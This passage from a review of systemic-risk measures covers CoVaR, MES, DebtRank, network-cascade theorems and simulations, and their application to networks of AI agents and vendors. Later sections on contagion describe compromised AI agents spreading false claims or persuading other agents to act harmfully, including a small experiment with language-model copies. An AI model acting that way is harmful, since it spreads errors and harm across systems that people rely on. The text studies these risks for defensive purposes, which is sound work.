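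Other studies agree only in part. López-Espinosa, Moreno and colleagues (2012), in *Short-term Wholesale Funding and Systemic Risk*, found that short-term wholesale funding was a key factor in systemic risk among large international banks, with weaker evidence for size and leverage. Size may be less informative in a sample where every bank is large. Borri and di Giorgio (2020) found that larger European banks, and those more exposed to trading, contributed more to systemic risk.

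The predicted value from such a regression is called forward ΔCoVaR. It is meant to catch risk that builds up in calm periods, when low volatility encourages firms to borrow more and take bigger positions. During the credit boom of 2003–06, ordinary ΔCoVaR was low while forward ΔCoVaR was relatively high. A regulator who relied only on the ordinary version would have been too lax before the crisis and too strict during it.

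Adrian and Brunnermeier tested the forward version of ΔCoVaR on the 2007–09 crisis. Using data up to the end of 2006, they predicted how ΔCoVaR would differ across 378 bank holding companies two years later. The forecast explained 36.6% of the variation, compared with 1% for a similar forecast based on each bank's own VaR. A one-year forecast made at the end of 2007 explained 17.8%, and a one-quarter forecast made in the third quarter of 2008 explained 78.9%.

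This is good evidence that ΔCoVaR captures something that VaR misses. But the test predicted ΔCoVaR itself, estimated from share prices in the crisis, so it shows only that the score can be forecast, not that banks with high scores did more damage. Oddly, the two-year forecast also did better than the one-year forecast, which suggests that the exact percentages depend heavily on the dates chosen.

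### Telling one bank from another

Banks can be ranked reliably only if their scores differ by more than the errors in those scores. Castro and Ferrari (2012), in *Measuring and testing for the systemically important financial institutions*, developed one test of whether a bank's ΔCoVaR differs from zero and another of whether one bank's ΔCoVaR is higher than another's. They applied the tests to 26 large European banks, using 4,594 daily observations of weekly returns from 1993 to 2012, after removing the influence of some common market factors.

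Castro and Ferrari concluded that "very few banks can actually be ranked". They also estimated a CoVaR for each bank given distress at each other bank, and only 150 of the 26 × 25 = 650 possible links were statistically significant. They note that the linear form of the model may be too restrictive, so a better model might distinguish more banks from one another.

These results are compatible with Borri and di Giorgio's finding that all 26 banks in their sample contributed significantly to systemic risk, because it is much easier to show that every bank contributes than to show that the seventh contributes more than the eighth. Testing can still improve a ranking. Tokpavi (2013), in *Testing for the Systemically Important Financial Institutions*, ranked 70 US institutions by testing whether pairs of them were equally risky. This ranking predicted their sensitivity to the crisis better than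 a ranking based directly on forecast CoVaR.

Danielsson, James and colleagues (2015), in *Can We Prove a Bank Guilty of Creating Systemic Risk?*, asked how accurate a ranking must be before a regulator should act on it. They compared a targeted policy, which makes only the banks identified as risky hold extra capital, with a blanket policy, which makes every bank hold it. The targeted policy is cheaper, but it leaves the economy exposed to risky banks that the measure fails to identify. If reliability is the share of risky banks that the regulator can identify with confidence, the targeted policy is better when:

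reliability ≥ (χ − κ)/(χ − ψκ)

Here χ is the expected cost of crises if risky banks hold little capital, κ is the cost of making all banks hold more, and ψ is the share of banks that are risky. With χ at 2.64% of yearly output, κ at 0.72% and ψ at 10%, the threshold is 75%.

To estimate actual reliability, Danielsson and colleagues took daily returns for the 200 largest US financial firms between 1974 and 2012. For each five-year window, they created 1,000 alternative histories by resampling the data in blocks of 40 days, which preserves runs of calm and turbulent days. They reranked the firms in each history and counted a firm as identified if it was in the top group in at least 90% of them. The table shows the average reliability of ΔCoVaR and of marginal expected shortfall (MES), which conditions on bad days for the market.

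| Firms treated as risky | Length of data | ΔCoVaR | MES |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 200 | 5 years | 1.5% | 27.4% |
| 20 of 200 | 5 years | 6.4% | 38.6% |
| 50 of 200 | 5 years | 21.0% | 53.7% |
| 50 of 200 | 2 years | 11.5% | 43.9% |

In the main case, with 20 risky firms, ΔCoVaR identified about one of them and MES identified about eight. Danielsson and colleagues assumed that both measures would be perfectly correct with unlimited data, so they missed the other firms because of estimation error alone.

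The comparison is somewhat unfair to ΔCoVaR, which used the worst 1% of days (about 13 in five years), while MES used the worst 5% (about 63). The 90% requirement is also strict. Danielsson and colleagues borrowed it from the criminal standard of "beyond a reasonable doubt" because extra capital puts a bank at a disadvantage against its rivals. Somebody choosing which AI provider to examine first could accept far more doubt, since a mistaken inspection does little harm. The firm ranked first by ΔCoVaR usually met even the 90% requirement.

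Errors can also put harmless firms on the list. In a 2014 draft, Güntay and Kupiec tested daily share returns for more than 3,500 US firms in 2006–2007. Their CoVaR test flagged almost 500 firms as systemically important, and their MES test about 1,000. Both flagged many more non-financial firms than financial ones. One reason is that skewed returns, where large moves are more common in one direction than in the other, can trigger the tests even without systemic risk.

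The published version, *Testing for Systemic Risk Using Stock Returns* (2016), covered only the 50 largest US financial institutions, and its CoVaR test identified systemic risk in just one. Given the 2008 crisis, it is hard to conclude that the other 49 posed none. In simulations, Güntay and Kupiec found that their tests, especially the CoVaR test, often missed systemic risk that was present. The standard errors were large and grew as tail dependence became stronger, so the estimates are least precise for the firms that a regulator most wants to find.

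### Rival measures pick different banks

Benoit, Colletaz and colleagues (2011), in *A Theoretical and Empirical Comparison of Systemic Risk Measures*, compared the top ten firms under each of ΔCoVaR, MES and the capital-based SRISK. They used 94 large US financial firms and 2,767 trading days from 2000 to 2010. On 45.7% of days, no firm was in all three top tens.

| Pair of measures | Average overlap between their top tens |
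|---|---|
| MES and ΔCoVaR | 43% |
| MES and SRISK | 18.9% |
| SRISK and ΔCoVaR | 9.9% |

On the last day of 2010, the top ten firms by SRISK and the top ten by ΔCoVaR had no firm in common. SRISK's list included very large banks such as Bank of America, Citigroup and JPMorgan, while ΔCoVaR's included H&R Block, Marshall & Ilsley and Janus Capital.

Some disagreement is expected because MES and SRISK condition on the system's distress, while ΔCoVaR conditions on the firm's. Benoit and colleagues make a more fundamental criticism, arguing that each measure largely reproduces something simpler. Differences in MES between firms mostly follow beta, the sensitivity of a firm's shares to the market, while SRISK mostly follows liabilities and leverage.

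ΔCoVaR is only weakly related to VaR across firms, so it is harder to replace with VaR when comparing them. But for a single firm over time, the quantile-regression version rises and falls with the firm's own VaR, because the slope b is fixed over the estimation period and only the gap between the firm's bad and median weeks can change. If a bank's ΔCoVaR doubles in a year, its own risk has doubled, but the increase gives no new information about its ties to other banks.

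Each list was stable from one day to the next, with rank correlations above 0.9. This rules out daily noise as the cause of the disagreement, but it doesn't show that the lists are accurate, because estimates on neighbouring days share nearly all their data. Danielsson, James and colleagues (2014), in *Model Risk of Risk Models*, found that risk models gave similar readings in calm periods but diverged significantly when markets were in distress, so the choice of model matters most when the estimates are most urgently needed.

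Benoit and colleagues point out that a firm's contribution to the risk of the system can't be measured even afterwards, so outcomes can't show which list is right. A backtest can show only whether losses exceeded the forecast as often as they should have. For a 99% CoVaR that conditions on losses of at least the bank's VaR, the bank should be in distress on 1% of days, and the system's losses should exceed the forecast on 1% of those. That is one day in 10,000, or about once in 40 years of trading. At the 95% level it is one day in 400, which makes testing more practical, but the events tested are much milder.

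In *Backtesting Marginal Expected Shortfall and Related Systemic Risk Measures*, Banulescu-Radu, Hurlin and colleagues (2020) developed backtests for all three measures and found that a GARCH-type model gave valid forecasts of MES and SRISK over a medium-term horizon. Dimitriadis and Hoga (2026) point out that backtests designed to be run once become more likely to produce a false alarm each time a supervisor repeats them. If twelve monthly tests were independent and each had a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in a year would be 46%.

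Recent work has also moved away from a single ranking of banks. Cornaro (2026) estimates ΔCoVaR and MES networks for banks in the 2023 European stress test, using daily data from 2015 to 2024, and assesses each bank both as a spreader and as an absorber of risk. The ΔCoVaR network is estimated with a penalised regression, which drops weak links. This is one response to Castro and Ferrari's finding that most possible links were statistically indistinguishable from zero.

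### When more risk means a lower score

More data would not fix every problem with these measures. In *Pitfalls in the use of systemic risk measures*, Löffler and Raupach (2015) avoided estimation error by studying models in which they knew the true risks. They still found ordinary cases in which a bank's measured contribution to systemic risk falls when the bank makes the system riskier.

In the basic model, each bank's return has two parts, one that depends on a shared factor and one that is private to the bank. Suppose ten equal banks have normal returns, and the shared and private parts each have a standard deviation of 2%. Each bank's 99% ΔCoVaR is then 3.6%. If one bank's private part doubles in standard deviation, the system's 99% VaR rises from 4.88% to 4.95%, but that bank's ΔCoVaR falls to 2.9%. The bank's covariance with the system rises by 27%, because the bank is a tenth of the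 system, but its standard deviation rises by 58%, so its correlation with the system falls.

A bank can also raise its rivals' ΔCoVaR by a larger percentage than its own. Suppose one bank makes up half the system and has a private standard deviation of 4%, while five small banks make up the other half and each have a private standard deviation of 1%. The shared factor still has a standard deviation of 2%. If the large bank increases its exposure to that factor by half, its own ΔCoVaR rises by 16% and each small bank's rises by 24%. A charge based on ΔCoVaR would then increase by a larger percentage for the small banks, even though they had changed nothing.

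Löffler and Raupach also modelled contagion, in which bad shocks at one bank spill over to others, and found that ΔCoVaR tended to give infectious banks low scores. This is a serious weakness if the goal is to find the AI agent whose failure would spread furthest. However, Löffler and Raupach add that it isn't obvious that an infectious bank should always score higher than the banks it infects. A regulator can stabilise the system by making the first bank less infectious or the others more resilient, and the better choice depends on the cost of each.

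### The case for a descriptive tool

Adrian and Brunnermeier offer ΔCoVaR as an analytical tool for describing how losses move together. They advise against making it a regulatory target or basing taxes on it because each firm's score depends on the risks that other firms take. A rule that makes firms borrow less changes every firm's score, so a tax based on last year's scores would change the behaviour that produced those scores. They argue that ΔCoVaR, used only for description, is not subject to Goodhart's law, the observation that a statistical pattern tends to break down once policymakers rely on it for control.

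This is a reasonable answer to Löffler and Raupach's examples, which are most worrying when banks have a reason to lower their scores. It also answers part of Danielsson and colleagues' case, since their 75% threshold applies to a costly penalty. It is less convincing against Castro and Ferrari, because even a purely descriptive list misleads if it ranks banks in an order the data can't support. Adrian and Brunnermeier suggest that the forward version might help identify systemically important institutions. They accept that tail measures are imprecise and see firm characteristics as a partial remedy, noting that the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, also relies on them. For most purposes, the data would support a few broad tiers with error ranges better than a numbered list. The Bayesian method of Bernardi and colleagues produces such ranges along with the estimates.

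### The loss data that AI lacks

All of these studies, including the critical ones, depend on share prices. These are public and provide a daily loss figure for every listed bank in a common unit. They also reflect damage that investors expect but that has not happened yet.

AI deployments have no similar data. Some providers belong to listed companies, but the share price of a large cloud company also reflects its other businesses. Operators may keep detailed records of errors, delays and costs, but each can define an error differently and has little reason to publish the results. Adrian and Brunnermeier required at least 260 weeks of returns from each firm, but few AI deployments are likely to run on the same model for five years. After a change of model, the older data partly describe a different system.

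Outage records would be easier to standardise, but they work poorly with quantile regression. If an agent is recorded only as up or down, the variable that replaces the bank's loss in the regression has just two values. The fitted line then joins the 99% system loss on days when the agent is up to that on days when it is down. Data from the days when the agent works can't help estimate the system loss on days when it fails, so the method loses its advantage over sorting the bad days directly, and the analyst has to wait for enough failures. Error rates and response times vary every day and would preserve that advantage if operators measured them the same way.

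The forward version also depends on the missing data. Adrian and Brunnermeier use characteristics such as size and leverage, and they learned how much weight to give each one by comparing it with ΔCoVaR estimates for hundreds of firms over four decades. An analyst could similarly score each AI provider by how many deployments rely on it and how many of those have no backup, but would have to choose the weights by judgement.

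## Theorems about cascades in networks of agents

Researchers who have no loss data can write down rules for how agents affect one another and derive the joint losses from those rules. The results are exact, but only for networks that follow the rules.

### Agents agreeing on a meeting time

The closest counterpart to CoVaR for networks of agents is in *Incremental Risk Assessment for Cascading Failures in Large-Scale Multi-Agent Systems*, by Guangyi Liu, Vivek Pandey, Christoforos Somarakis and Nader Motee. They compute the expected shortfall of one agent's deviation given that other agents have already failed. The agents have to agree on a time to meet, and they are simple controllers, such as robots in a team, rather than language models.

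Each agent i has a belief x_i about the meeting time and keeps adjusting it towards its neighbours' beliefs:

dx_i(t) = Σ_j k_ij [x_j(t − τ) − x_i(t − τ)] dt + b dw_i(t)

Here k_ij is the strength of the link between agents i and j, τ is the communication delay, and b dw_i is random noise that affects each agent separately. An agent's deviation, y_i, is the gap between its belief and the group's current average. The agent fails if this gap exceeds a tolerance c.

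After enough time the deviations are jointly normal. Their variances σ_i² and covariances σ_ij depend only on the wiring, the delay and the noise. If agent i has a deviation of y_i, agent j's deviation is still normal, with:

mean = (σ_ij / σ_i²) × y_i

variance = σ_j² − σ_ij² / σ_i²

Liu and colleagues use these two numbers to calculate the average size of agent j's deviation in its worst 10% of cases. The same formulas, written with matrices, cover several failures at once.

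The observed deviation changes only the mean, so even an extreme observation never raises the variance. Mainik and Schaanning found this weakness in "exactly this bad" conditioning. Liu and colleagues also derive a version for "at least this bad", but it has to be evaluated numerically.

Their one-step update is useful during an incident. When another agent, k, fails, the forecast for agent j moves in proportion to how surprising k's deviation was:

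new mean for j = old mean for j + (σ̃_jk / σ̃_k²) × (observed y_k − expected y_k)

The tildes mark quantities that already account for the earlier failures. A monitor can therefore reuse its previous calculation instead of inverting a larger matrix after every failure.

For example, suppose 20 agents form a complete graph, so that they all talk to one another. If one agent deviates by 4 minutes, the expected deviation of each of the others is −4/19, or −0.21 minutes. If a second agent also deviates by 4 minutes, the surprise is 4.21 minutes. The update subtracts an eighteenth of that surprise from each remaining forecast, lowering it to −0.44 minutes.

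It makes no difference which agents fail in a complete graph, because every position is the same. It also makes no difference which single agent fails in a cycle, where the agents form a ring and each talks to the same number of neighbours on either side. Agents near the failure are at more risk than those far away, but this pattern is the same wherever on the ring the failure occurs. In both graphs, all agents would tie in a ranking by how much their failure endangers the rest.

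Position does matter on a path, where the agents form a line. Liu and colleagues report that risk concentrates near the failed agent, and that multiple failures create a single region of high risk if they are neighbouring and separate peaks if they are scattered.

More links do not always help, because when there is a delay, agents that listen to many others react strongly to old information and can overshoot. In a complete graph of 20 agents with a delay of 0.05, the paper's formulas imply that each agent's variance is about 11% above the lowest that any wiring could achieve. Weakening every link by about a quarter would remove the excess. With 32 agents and the same delay, the complete graph would never settle.

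Calculating any of these numbers requires knowing the delay, the noise and the link strengths exactly. In *Distributionally Robust Cascading Risk in Multi-Agent Rendezvous*, Pandey and Motee (2025) instead let each parameter vary within a known range and compute the worst case. That would suit AI agents better, although someone would still have to supply the ranges.

### Why conditioning barely singles out the hub

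In a star graph, one hub communicates with all the other agents, and they communicate only with the hub, so the hub's failure would seem the most dangerous. The table gives the expected shifts for 20 agents and a delay of 0.05. Liu and colleagues do not report these values, which are calculated here from their star-graph formulas.

| Agent with deviation y | Shift at each (other) edge agent | Shift at the hub | Sum of shifts |
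|---|---|---|---|
| An edge agent | −0.055y | −0.009y | −y |
| The hub | −0.053y | – | −y |

The hub's deviation moves the edge agents slightly less than another edge agent's would. The last column shows why. Deviations are gaps from the group average, so they always add up to zero, which is why the covariance matrix in Pandey and Motee is singular. If one agent is y above the average, the other 19 must together be y below it, an average of −0.053y each, whichever agent it is.

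The hub would drop to last if the condition were equally rare for every agent, as Adrian and Brunnermeier recommend. It receives input from every other agent and stays close to the average, so by the same formulas its standard deviation is only 0.40 times that of an edge agent. An equally rare deviation is therefore smaller at the hub and comes with smaller shifts in the other agents.

The formulas also conflict with the paper's discussion, which describes the hub as the agent most at risk when others fail. At these settings, the formulas imply that an edge agent's deviation shifts the hub about a sixth as much as it shifts another edge agent.

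The results are also odd for a path of 20 agents with the same delay. The covariance formula implies that a deviation of y at one end goes with a shift of about 0.84y at its neighbour, almost nothing at the ninth agent and −0.53y at the far end. If we add up the sizes of all the shifts, again comparing equally rare deviations, an end agent scores about twice as high as a middle one, even though only removing the middle agent would disconnect the rest. End agents score high because they drift furthest when the two halves of the line disagree, so a large deviation at the end is good evidence of such a disagreement.

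In the paper's case studies, the tolerance is 4, and the paper's formulas give an agent in the complete graph a standard deviation of about 0.003. A failure of that agent would be more than a thousand standard deviations from normal, so it would have to come from something outside the model, such as a bug. The conditional formulas would then no longer describe what happens next.

If an agent breaks and keeps announcing the same wrong time, the update rule, ignoring noise, draws every other agent towards that time. When the hub is stuck, the edge agents close about two thirds of the gap in roughly one unit of time. When an edge agent is stuck, the others need about 20 units to close the same share, because the hub also receives times from 18 working agents. Intervention therefore shows that the hub is far more dangerous than an edge agent, a difference that conditioning hides. Experiments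 that make one agent fail have measured such hub effects directly.

### The floor under a shared shock

The floor that a shared fault sets on a fleet's risk follows from a simple model, in which Nagaraj and Lee give agent k the loss:

L_k = a_k J + ξ_k

J is a shock to the whole fleet that equals M with probability p and zero otherwise. The loading a_k measures how strongly the shock affects agent k, and the loadings average 1. The private fault ξ_k is independent of everything else and has mean μ.

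In a large fleet the private faults average out to μ. The fleet's average loss is therefore M + μ when the shock occurs and μ when it does not. Take the expected shortfall over the worst share s of cases. If the shock is rarer than that, every occurrence falls within the worst cases and makes up a fraction p/s of them. The expected shortfall of the average loss is then:

ES = M × p/s + μ

If a shared fault has magnitude 1 and probability 1%, and we ignore private faults, the average loss in the worst 5% of cases is 0.01/0.05 = 0.20, while the expected loss is 0.01. The number of agents does not appear in the formula.

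For comparison, suppose there is no shared shock and each agent fails independently on 1% of days. The expected loss is still 0.01, but the expected shortfall is about 0.034 with 100 agents and 0.012 with 10,000. Adding agents therefore removes nearly all of the gap between expected shortfall and expected loss.

The floor is lower for a wider tail, at 0.10 for the worst 10% of cases. The 95% VaR would be zero because the shock happens on fewer than 5% of days.

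Each agent adds to the floor in proportion to its loading, a_k, so an analyst could use the theorem to rank agents by loading, although Nagaraj and Lee do not propose this. Identical copies of one model have the same loading, so they tie, as they do under ΔCoVaR. Whether spreading agents across several providers would lower the total risk is disputed.

Agents may also respond to one another. Nagaraj and Lee model this by adding a fraction λ of the other agents' average loss to each agent's own. The fleet's average then becomes:

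average loss = (J + average private fault) / (1 − λ)

If agents pass on half of what they see, the average loss doubles, and in the example the floor rises from 0.20 to 0.40. This response only magnifies an existing shock. Without a shock, the average loss of a large fleet settles at a constant that is higher than before but no more variable.

That changes if λ rises under stress. Suppose every agent runs on a different model and has an average private loss of 0.01. On 99% of days the agents ignore one another, but on the other 1% each adds 90% of the fleet's average loss to its own. The fleet's average loss is then 0.01 on ordinary days and 0.10 on stressful ones. The expected loss is 0.011, but the expected shortfall for the worst 5% of cases is 0.028. A list of providers would not reveal this risk, because no two agents share a supplier. Nagaraj and Lee propose dividing the fleet into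 groups that face separate sources of stress, or designing agents that do not become more deferential in a crisis. They assume that deference rises under stress and do not measure it.

### When an outbreak takes hold

Unlike a shared shock, which hits many agents at once, contagion starts with one agent and spreads along links. Nagaraj and Lee apply a standard result about random networks to contagion among agents that can compromise one another, for example through shared tools.

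In their model, each link transmits the fault with the same probability, independently of the others. The branching ratio β is the average number of links per agent multiplied by that probability. If agents have three links on average and half of the links transmit, β is 1.5. If β is below 1, each compromised agent compromises fewer than one other on average, and the outbreak dies out after reaching a handful of agents. If β is above 1, the outbreak may grow until it reaches a fixed share of the fleet, S.

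The size of S follows from the chance that an agent escapes. In a large random network, the number of an agent's links that would transmit has a Poisson distribution with an average of β. Each of those links leads to an agent inside the large outbreak with probability S. The chance that none of them does is e^(−βS), and this must equal the share of agents that escape:

1 − S = e^(−βS)

For β = 1.5, the solution is S = 0.58. Nagaraj and Lee also show that dividing the fleet into equal, sealed segments confines an outbreak to the segment where it starts. With four segments, an outbreak can reach at most 0.58/4, or about 15%, of the fleet.

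| Branching ratio | Share reached if the outbreak takes hold | Share reached with four sealed segments |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | close to none | close to none |
| 1.1 | 18% | 4% |
| 1.5 | 58% | 15% |
| 2.0 | 80% | 20% |

These figures apply only to outbreaks that take hold. A fault that starts at a random agent takes hold with probability S, so at β = 1.5 the average reach is 0.58 × 0.58, or 34%.

The 15% cap also assumes that β stays at 1.5 inside each segment, which means that agents replace their links to other segments with new ones inside their own. If they didn't, each agent would lose about three quarters of its links, the branching ratio would fall to about 0.38, and no outbreak would take hold.

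Sealing off segments helps much less against an attacker. Nagaraj and Lee note that the cap applies to a single starting point. An attacker who can compromise one agent in each of the four segments can bring the total back to 58%. An outbreak may also spread in more than one way. A compromised agent could exploit a shared tool or write a message that persuades another agent to do something harmful. If the agents' infectiousness meets a certain condition, the branching ratios for these two routes add up. A technical ratio of 0.7 and a persuasion ratio of 0.6 both look safe, but the combined ratio of 1.3 allows an outbreak to reach 42% of the fleet.

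The theorem treats all agents as interchangeable, but the same assumptions can be used to illustrate a ranking. If agents have three links on average and the transmission probability is one half, a fault that starts at an agent with one link takes hold with probability 0.5 × 0.58, or 29%. For an agent with ten links, the probability is 97%. An outbreak that takes hold reaches 58% of the fleet in either case. Both probabilities exceed 10%, so the 90% CoVaR, conditional on the fault starting at the given agent, is 58% of the fleet for both. The two agents therefore tie on CoVaR, even though their expected losses are 17% and 56% of the fleet.

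Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026) prove in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* that the effect of adding links on the branching ratio depends on how agents divide their communication. If every link carries a fixed amount of exposure, adding links raises the ratio. If each agent splits a fixed communication budget among its recipients, adding recipients weakens each link, and the ratio stays the same at any density.

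The researchers tested the case of fixed exposure with six copies of the language model grok-4.3. In each trial, one copy spread a false claim, and they counted how many of its direct neighbours adopted the claim.

| Links per agent | Average number of neighbours that adopted the claim | Share of exposed neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.333 |
| 4 | 1.333 | 0.333 |
| 5 | 1.667 | 0.333 |

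At every density, a third of the exposed neighbours adopted the claim, which fits a constant transmission probability. But the experiment had only six agents, so it can't test predictions about large outbreaks.

Niu and colleagues also explain why designers can't simply remove links. Suppose 32 agents are each right 65% of the time, independently, and each takes a majority vote with its neighbours. To be right 90% of the time, an agent needs at least 16 neighbours. In one of their illustrations, errors start to multiply at 25 links per agent, so an agent can have 16 to 24. If agents are twice as likely to accept an error, errors start to multiply at 13 links, and no network meets both requirements.

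The assumption of independent links may be wrong for language models. Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026), in *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, measured how an agent's probability of adopting a claim changes as more of its peers endorse it. The curve was S-shaped, so one endorsement had little effect and several had a large one. Claims also spread further in clustered networks, where an agent's neighbours tend to be linked to each other, than in random ones. This is a serious problem for applying the theorem to persuasion, because the random networks it covers contain almost no clusters. A tightly knit team of agents could be at more risk than its branching ratio suggests. Removing a claim the agents had agreed on was also far harder than establishing it.

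### Passing a failure through a known map

An analyst who knows every link in a network does not need to assume random wiring. The analyst can suppose that each member fails in turn, trace the damage through the network, and rank each member by the total damage it causes. Researchers have two well-known ways of doing this for banks.

Eisenberg and Noe (2001), in *Systemic Risk in Financial Systems*, work out what every firm pays when some can't pay in full. A firm either pays all its debts or divides what it has among its creditors in proportion to what it owes them. What it has depends on what other firms pay it, so they solve for all the payments at once. They prove that a consistent set of payments always exists, and is unique under mild conditions.

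Suppose A owes 10 each to B and C, and B owes 12 to C. B has 5 of its own. If A has 20, everyone is paid. If A has only 8, it pays 4 to each creditor. B then has 9, which is less than the 12 it owes, so it fails too and pays all 9 to C. C receives 13 instead of 22. Of A's shortfall of 12, B's owners bear 3 and C bears 9.

The losses in this example add up to the original 12 because clearing only distributes them. The method is a poor fit for wrong information, because if an agent sends a false claim to ten others, all ten can act on it in full. Clearing might work better for scarce capacity, such as when a provider can serve only 40% of its usual requests and cuts every customer by the same proportion.

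Clearing gives the outcome of one shock, but a tail measure has to account for many possible shocks. *Systemic values-at-risk and their sample-average approximations* (2024) combines the clearing model with a value at risk for the whole system.

*DebtRank* (Battiston, Puliga and colleagues, 2012) introduced a measure of the same name that also counts damage short of default. The measure estimates the share of the network's economic value that one member's distress could affect. The version in *DebtRank-transparency* (2013) defines the impact of i on j as the amount j lent to i divided by j's capital, capped at 1. It weights each bank by its share of all loans made and leaves out the initial distress, so a bank does not score highly just for being large.

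In an example with three banks, A, B and C, B has capital of 10 and has lent 4 to A. C has capital of 5 and has lent 1 to A and 3 to B. The impacts are 0.4 from A to B, 0.2 from A to C, and 0.6 from B to C. B and C have each lent half of the total, so each has a weight of 0.5. A has lent nothing, so its weight is zero.

If A defaults, B loses 40% of its capital and C loses 20%. In the next step, B passes on its distress, which costs C another 0.6 × 0.4 = 24%. C's total loss is 44%, and A's DebtRank is:

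0.5 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.44 = 0.42

If B defaults instead, C loses 60% and B's DebtRank is 0.30. C's DebtRank is zero because nobody has lent to it. ΔCoVaR could still give C a high score, since C is in trouble whenever A or B is.

The original method lets each bank pass on distress only once. Bardoscia, Battiston and colleagues (2015), in *DebtRank*, show that this can seriously understate losses when the network has loops. Their version lets banks pass on every new loss. Suppose B has also lent 5 to C, so C's distress affects B with an impact of 0.5. After A defaults, the original method stops with B at 50% and C at 44%. If banks pass on every new loss, B reaches 71% and C 63%.

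In this example, each round adds less than the one before. Bardoscia and colleagues prove that this happens whenever the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of impacts is below 1 in absolute value. If that eigenvalue is above 1, even a small shock grows until at least one bank defaults. The eigenvalue plays the same role as the branching ratio, but it is calculated from the actual links instead of an average over random ones.

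For AI, the impact of i on j could be the share of j's work that stops when i goes down, after allowing for any backup. In the earlier example with eleven deployments, the provider's failure would affect six others and the hub's would affect four. The remaining deployments would each affect none, so the ties and reversals that conditioning produced would disappear. This works only if the map includes the provider. DebtRank also leaves out how often each member fails.

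The need for a full map has been a problem even in banking. Battiston and colleagues applied DebtRank to 22 institutions that received large emergency loans from the US Federal Reserve in 2008–2010. The loans between these institutions were confidential, so Battiston and colleagues used the shares that the institutions owned in one another as a stand-in. Average DebtRank rose from 0.08 early in the crisis to 0.52 at its peak. The correlation between an institution's DebtRank and its size was always below 0.4, so a list of the largest banks would have missed some of what DebtRank measured.

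Bardoscia and colleagues had balance sheets for 183 European banks, which gave each bank's total lending to and borrowing from other banks, but not which banks had lent to which. They generated 100 plausible networks from these totals and averaged the results. The banks that could do the most damage were also the most vulnerable to trouble at other banks.

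## Simulated failures of a bank or an AI provider

When a network's rules are too complicated to solve with equations, researchers can simulate the failure of its members. The resulting ranking holds only under the chosen rules, and the simulation can't show that real banks or agents follow them.

### A bank that receives payments but cannot send them

*Cyber Risk and the U.S. Financial System* (Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee, 2020) simulates a cyberattack on a large US bank. It uses records of real payments over Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's system for large transfers between financial institutions. In the main scenario, the attacked bank can receive payments but can't send any for a full day, so it accumulates money that other banks expected to receive. Another bank counts as impaired if its reserves at the end of the day are far enough below their past average.

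An attack on one of the five most active banks impairs 6% of institutions on average. Many of the impaired institutions are very large, and together the group holds 38% of bank assets, excluding the attacked bank's. In the journal version, *Cyber risk and the US financial system* (2022), the average is 31% of the network. As with AI deployments, counting the affected members gives a very different result from weighting them by size.

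A company that supplies services to several banks can do more damage than any of these banks does on average. Payment records don't show which banks share a provider, so Eisenbach and colleagues used regulators' lists of the clients of major service providers. If an attack reaches all the clients of a provider that serves several large and medium-sized banks at once, banks with 60% of assets become impaired on average. This scenario starts with many banks in trouble instead of one, so the result doesn't mean that each client spreads more damage. But the 60% figure is still the relevant one for a supervisor deciding whether to inspect a bank or its supplier.

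Small banks can be dangerous as a group. On 9% of days, the researchers could find a group of domestic banks, each with less than $10 billion in assets, that could impair at least one of the largest institutions. When they raised the limit to $50 billion per bank, they could find such a group on 40% of days. Scoring each bank separately would miss these groups.

Attacks on the worst days of the seasonal cycle do about 11% more damage than attacks on a typical day, and choosing the worst date for a particular bank adds another 38%. Simulating the same bank's failure on every day in the records and taking the loss exceeded on one day in ten would give a CoVaR based on intervention instead of observation, but it would understate the danger from an attacker who can choose the day.

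For all these figures, the researchers assumed that the other banks carry on as usual. When they instead let banks hold back payments to protect themselves, the impairment grew by only about 1%, but the withheld payments could exceed 2.5 times daily US GDP. Losses also grow with the length of the attack, with the average shortfall in the system rising from $122 billion on the first day to $1 trillion by the fifth.

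The AI counterpart of the attacked bank would be an agent that keeps accepting tasks but returns no results. Other agents might wait longer for it than for one that was visibly down.

### Compromised AI vendors in an invented banking system

*Cyber-Financial Contagion* (Leytes, 2026) applies a similar method to AI vendors that serve banks. Its 60 vendors and 220 banks are all invented. The best-connected vendor serves 194 banks, and the median vendor serves 32.

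In each simulation, Leytes compromises one vendor. The compromised vendor can infect other vendors that share a client with it, and it keeps impairing its own clients until it installs a patch. A bank is more likely to be impaired if it relies heavily on that vendor and on AI in general. Badly impaired banks pass losses on to other banks, which default if the losses are too large for their capital.

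Leytes ran six simulations for each selected vendor, drawing the vendors from three tiers of criticality, a score for how important a vendor is. Top-tier vendors caused 8.3 times the mean loss that middle-tier vendors did, although their criticality was only 3.1 times as high. Leytes sees this as evidence that the cascade magnifies differences between vendors.

This comes close to a ranking of AI vendors by the damage their failure would cause, but Leytes largely built the order into the data by giving more clients to vendors with higher criticality. The size of the gap is more informative than its direction, though it also depends on invented settings. Six runs per vendor are far too few to estimate a 90% CoVaR or to distinguish between vendors in the same tier.

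Leytes also trained a model to predict which vendors would set off a cascade. Given one vendor that would and one that wouldn't, the model scores the first higher about 82% of the time. But the invented incident records follow a formula in which severity, criticality and slow patching all raise the odds of a cascade, and the model receives all three as inputs, so it may mostly have recovered the formula. Leytes warns that none of the numbers is a forecast for a real institution.

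### False news at one provider

*Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) presents the most detailed simulation of AI agents that share providers. The agents manage clients' investments, and the system loss is the fall they cause in the stock market.

The market has 20 shares. Kohli draws their underlying returns in blocks from the real returns of 20 large US companies between 1990 and 2022. Each agent runs on one provider's model and forms a view of every share. In the main version, 40% of the variance in that view is specific to the client, about 29% is common to all providers, and about 31% is specific to the agent's provider. Agents also expect recent trends to continue.

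An agent updates its preferred portfolio when its client talks to it, which happens more often after large market moves. The agent also checks risk every day. Half of the agents have a volatility target, which makes them reduce their holdings when prices become more volatile. Three in ten have a drawdown control, which halves their holdings once the client's portfolio has fallen more than 15% from its peak.

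Selling pushes prices down according to a square-root rule:

price fall = Y × volatility × √(selling that the market has not yet absorbed)

Kohli sets the constant Y to 1. Four times as much selling causes twice the fall. The market absorbs about 5% of the remaining selling each day.

Because the simulation keeps the underlying returns separate, Kohli can isolate the part of each price move that the agents caused. The tail measure, synchronized liquidation at risk (SLaR), uses the 1% quantile of these moves over five days:

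SLaR_99 = −(1% quantile of the agents' effect on the index over five days)

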